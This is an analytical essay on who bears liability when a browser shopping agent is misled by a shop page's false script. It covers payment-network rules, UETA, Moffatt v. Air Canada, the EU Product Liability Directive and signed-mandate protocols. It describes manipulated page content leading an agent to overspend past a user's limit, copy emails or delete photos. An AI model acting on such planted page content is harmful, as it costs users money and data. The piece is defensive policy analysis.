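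An agent can also follow its instructions and buy something useless. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of a flight that meets all the user's conditions but allows only one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. The headphones user has a stronger argument because the £80 limit was explicit, but needs a record of having set it.

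*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to TinyFish, Visa's rules now hold cardholders responsible for an agent's purchases as if they had made the purchases themselves. Chargeflow describes the rules dated 24 October similarly and adds that they create no new dispute procedure. Mastercard's public guide from May has no category for agents either. The nearest category for credit cards is goods that are "not as agreed", which fits badly here because the shop delivered what its server recorded.

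American Express plans to go further. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, it promises to protect US cardholders when a registered agent's purchase "deviates from the Card Member-authenticated purchase intent". If the agent had sent American Express the £80 limit, the £119 order would seem to qualify, whatever caused the agent's mistake. The cardholder would first have to try to return the goods. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as for the "best" headphones, so the protection might not help a user whose agent chose a product because of a script's false recommendation.

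### Is the user bound by the order?

If the shop and the user were American, the answer would depend partly on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, two parties' software can form a contract even if no person reviews what it does. According to the drafters' commentary, such software is a tool, and people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. The user therefore can't escape the order just because an agent placed it.

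Section 10 deals with errors, in three ways:

- **An agreed check.** If both sides have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors and only one side follows it, that side can cancel the effect of an error the procedure would have caught.
- **A person's own mistake.** Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software can undo the transaction if the software offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person must report it promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it.
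- **Everything else.** The contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

The rule on personal mistakes probably doesn't apply to the headphones case, because the user gave the right instruction and the agent got the purchase wrong. The section refers to an error made by an individual, and the drafters' commentary confirms that it excludes errors made by software. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule more broadly, as a way for people to avoid purchases by an agent that gave them no chance to correct an error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) likewise advises agent providers to let customers review transactions before they go through.

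The ordinary law of mistake is more promising. A US court can sometimes undo a contract if one side was mistaken and the other had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault in causing it. The user could argue that the shop's own page caused the mistake. The shop could reply that its server accurately recorded a £119 order and that anyone who delegates shopping to an agent accepts some risk. Even if the user wins, the court will usually cancel the purchase without compensating the user for any further loss.

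### Air Canada and its chatbot

A Canadian case gives the user's claim against the shop some support. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied in time but didn't get the refund.

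In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held Air Canada "responsible for all the information on its website", whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. It found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

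So the headphone shop could hardly disown the false price because a supplier's script displayed it. But *Moffatt* has important limits. Business Law Today notes that it came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. It also involved neither a hacked script nor an AI agent acting for the customer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal didn't consider what difference an outside supplier would make.

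The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, carelessly gave him misleading information and caused him a loss because he reasonably relied on it. A shop that had reviewed and monitored its scripts might show that it took reasonable care. It could also argue that the user never relied on the £79 price because only the agent saw it. That argument seems weak if the law treats the agent as the user's tool.

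The size of the loss depends on how it is measured. The tribunal described the usual measure as the difference between the price paid and the market value. If the headphones are worth £95, the user would recover nothing for them and perhaps something for an unwanted protection plan. But the tribunal also aimed to put Moffatt in the position that accurate information would have produced. If the agent had seen the true price, it would have bought nothing, which supports a full refund in return for the goods.

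### Software as a product

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products, even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and counts AI providers as manufacturers. The corrected text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An agent already on sale by then may fall outside the directive unless an update changes it enough to count as a new product.

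For browser agents, the directive's main limit is the type of damage it covers. It applies to death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover financial loss alone or a breach of privacy, so it wouldn't apply to the £39 overpayment or the copied emails. It could apply if text on the shop's page led the agent to delete the user's family photographs, though a user who could restore them from a backup at no cost might have no material loss.

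| Basis for the claim | £39 overpayment | Copied emails | Deleted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Yes, if the shop was careless | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| UETA, section 10 | May undo the order, but provides no damages | No | No |
| Product Liability Directive | No | No | Yes, if a defect in the agent allowed the deletion |

Where the directive does apply, an agent's provider has few ways to avoid liability. A security weakness can make a product defective, and a warning that the agent may make mistakes isn't enough to make a defective agent safe. The provider can't exclude its liability by contract or reduce it by blaming the attacker, though the user's carelessness can reduce it. The provider has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge of the time, but researchers have known about prompt injection for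 years.

The user would still have to prove that the agent was defective. A court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the provider refuses, although the provider can try to rebut the presumption. A court must also presume a defect if the user shows that one is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it.

The testing script is software, so its vendor might count as a manufacturer under the directive, even though false information isn't itself a product. The user would still need to have suffered a kind of damage the directive covers.

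### What a signed authorisation proves

Payment companies are building systems that record what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google's version, in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed documents called mandates. If the user isn't present at the purchase, the headphones order would go as follows:

1. The agent writes down the conditions, including the £80 limit. The user approves and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model. This is the open mandate.
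2. The agent reads the shop's page, where the script displays £79, and requests a checkout.
3. The shop's server prepares a checkout for £119 and signs it.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of this checkout and sends it with the open one.
5. The shop's software compares the checkout with the user's conditions. Since £119 is more than £80, it has to refuse the order.

A separate payment mandate lets the company that supplies the card credentials make a similar check. If everyone follows the protocol, AP2 should prevent this overpayment, because the script can change the price on the page but not a checkout that the shop's server has signed. In the US, AP2 might also count as an agreed security procedure under section 10 of UETA, which would give the user a way to cancel if the shop skipped the check.

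But suppose the user wants headphones under £100 with at least 30 hours of battery life. The shop sells a £95 pair that lasts 20 hours, and the script changes the displayed figure to 40. The signed checkout correctly states the product and price, so every signature is valid even though the headphones don't meet the user's battery requirement. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of conditions, but the shop's software could check battery life only if the signed checkout included it.

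The AP2 specification presents verified mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". This claim is too strong when an agent is involved, because the mandates record what the agent signed, not the page it read beforehand. The specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants, or the procedures for handling disputes and keeping records. AP2 aims to give payment networks evidence that helps them decide who is accountable.

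Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops recognise legitimate agents. The agent signs its request, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that this shows the request is authentic and unaltered. The request can also indicate that the agent wants to buy a particular product and whether the customer has an account, according to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. The signature covers what the agent sends to the shop, so it doesn't protect against the false price, which the agent reads from the shop's page. Visa gave no details at launch of how it would handle disputes over unauthorised purchases, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

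Mastercard Agent Pay gives agents special payment tokens, which Mastercard's *Agentic commerce momentum* says identify the agent that acted and apply the permissions and limits the user has set. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, which links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the agent's interaction with the merchant in one record, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* (2026). This record could prove that the user set an £80 limit, but it would also have to include a copy of the page to prove that the page displayed £79.

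### Records that could settle the dispute

TinyFish's *Market Pulse* lists evidence that the dispute system doesn't yet collect, such as what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and why it chose one option over another. If a script misled the agent, investigators would also need to know what the page displayed and which code was running.

| Record | What it could show | Who could keep it | Privacy cost |
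|---|---|---|---|
| The page as the agent saw it | The false £79 price | The agent provider or the user's device | High, because it may include addresses, messages or account details |
| Script files and their hashes | Whether the code had changed since the shop approved it | The shop, the script vendor or the user's browser | Low for a file everyone receives, higher for one made for a particular visitor |
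| Tool registrations | Which tools the page offered, and which script added them if the browser tracks that | The browser or the agent provider | Low for names and descriptions, high if the record includes the inputs |
| The agent's actions | That it clicked where "Add to basket" had been | The agent provider or the user's device | High, because it reveals what the user did and typed |
| Mandates and receipts | The user's limit and the order the shop accepted | The agent provider, the shop and the payment firms, each with its own part | Moderate, because they include purchases and spending limits |
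| The shop's price history and order log | That the true price was £95 | The shop | Low for prices, moderate for orders |

No single record is enough to prove that a script misled the agent. A screenshot could prove that the agent saw £79, but the shop might blame a browser extension on the user's computer. A changed script hash would support the user's claim, but a script can keep the same hash and fetch the false price as data. A full record of what each script downloaded and changed, combined with the shop's price history, would make a much stronger case.

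The user may also be unable to collect evidence later. Moffatt won partly with a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Unless the agent saved a screenshot, the headphones user has none and can't take one later, because the script displays £95 when the user opens the page in an ordinary browser. Chargeflow advises sellers to keep a signed record of consent and to flag agents' orders, but neither would show the false price.

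Storing every page an agent sees would create a large collection of private information that thieves could target. The agent could instead keep the captures on the user's device and send only a hash of each one to an independent record keeper. In a dispute, the user could hand over the relevant capture. The matching hash would show that nobody had altered it since the purchase, but not that the agent had captured the page honestly.

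Payment schemes already try to limit what each company receives. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes selective disclosure, which shares only the details that a particular check or dispute requires. Page captures would need similar treatment, since a dispute over headphones doesn't require the emails the agent read during the same task. Courts can also encourage companies to keep records. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure.

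### The shop, the agent's provider or both

The best argument for making the shop pay is that it chose the testing script and could have removed it. The shop also knew the true price, which the agent could not reliably check on the page. A refund would cost the shop less than £119 because it would get the headphones back. Requiring such refunds would give shops more reason to keep unnecessary scripts off pages used for purchases.

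That argument is weaker for the copied emails. The shop has no connection with the user's email account and can't decide whether an agent should open it. A small shop could face claims far larger than the value of anything it sold, and might respond by blocking agents. Mondaq's *AI agents are starting to act inside the transaction* suggests that a ruling involving Perplexity has strengthened shops' ability to do so. If a shop expressly withdraws an agent's access, the agent's maker, and potentially its user, could face liability under anti-hacking laws.

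The agent's provider decides which accounts the agent may combine in one task and when the agent must ask the user, so the provider is better able to prevent losses that spread beyond the shop. It can also share the cost among many customers. For example, if one purchase in 100,000 went wrong and cost a user £39, a charge of 0.039p per purchase would cover the refunds.

But if a provider had to pay for every false price, it would be covering losses caused by pages it doesn't control. Shops would have less reason to check their scripts. The provider might also restrict its agent to large retailers, or ask for approval so often that users stopped reading the requests.

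Making both companies liable would suit the user, who usually can't tell whether the page or the agent was at fault. The user could claim the full amount from either company, and the two would divide the cost using records that the user doesn't have. The Product Liability Directive already works this way when several companies are liable for the same damage. However, a large provider could use its contracts to pass the cost back to small shops, even when its own agent was mostly at fault.

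The best arrangement is probably to let the user claim from either the shop or the agent's provider, and then divide the cost according to what each could have prevented. The shop would normally pay for false statements about its own goods and charges. The provider would pay when its agent took data from other accounts or ignored a limit it could have checked against a signed total. If a script vendor's poor security caused the problem, the shop could try to recover its share under its contract with the vendor.

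A right to sue isn't much use to someone who has lost £39. The tribunal that heard Moffatt's case was designed to be quick and cheap, but its decision came 15 months after Moffatt booked the first flight. A card issuer could refund the user first and then recover the money from the shop or the agent's provider. American Express's planned protection would provide the refund, at least when the agent is registered and the instruction is as clear as an £80 limit.
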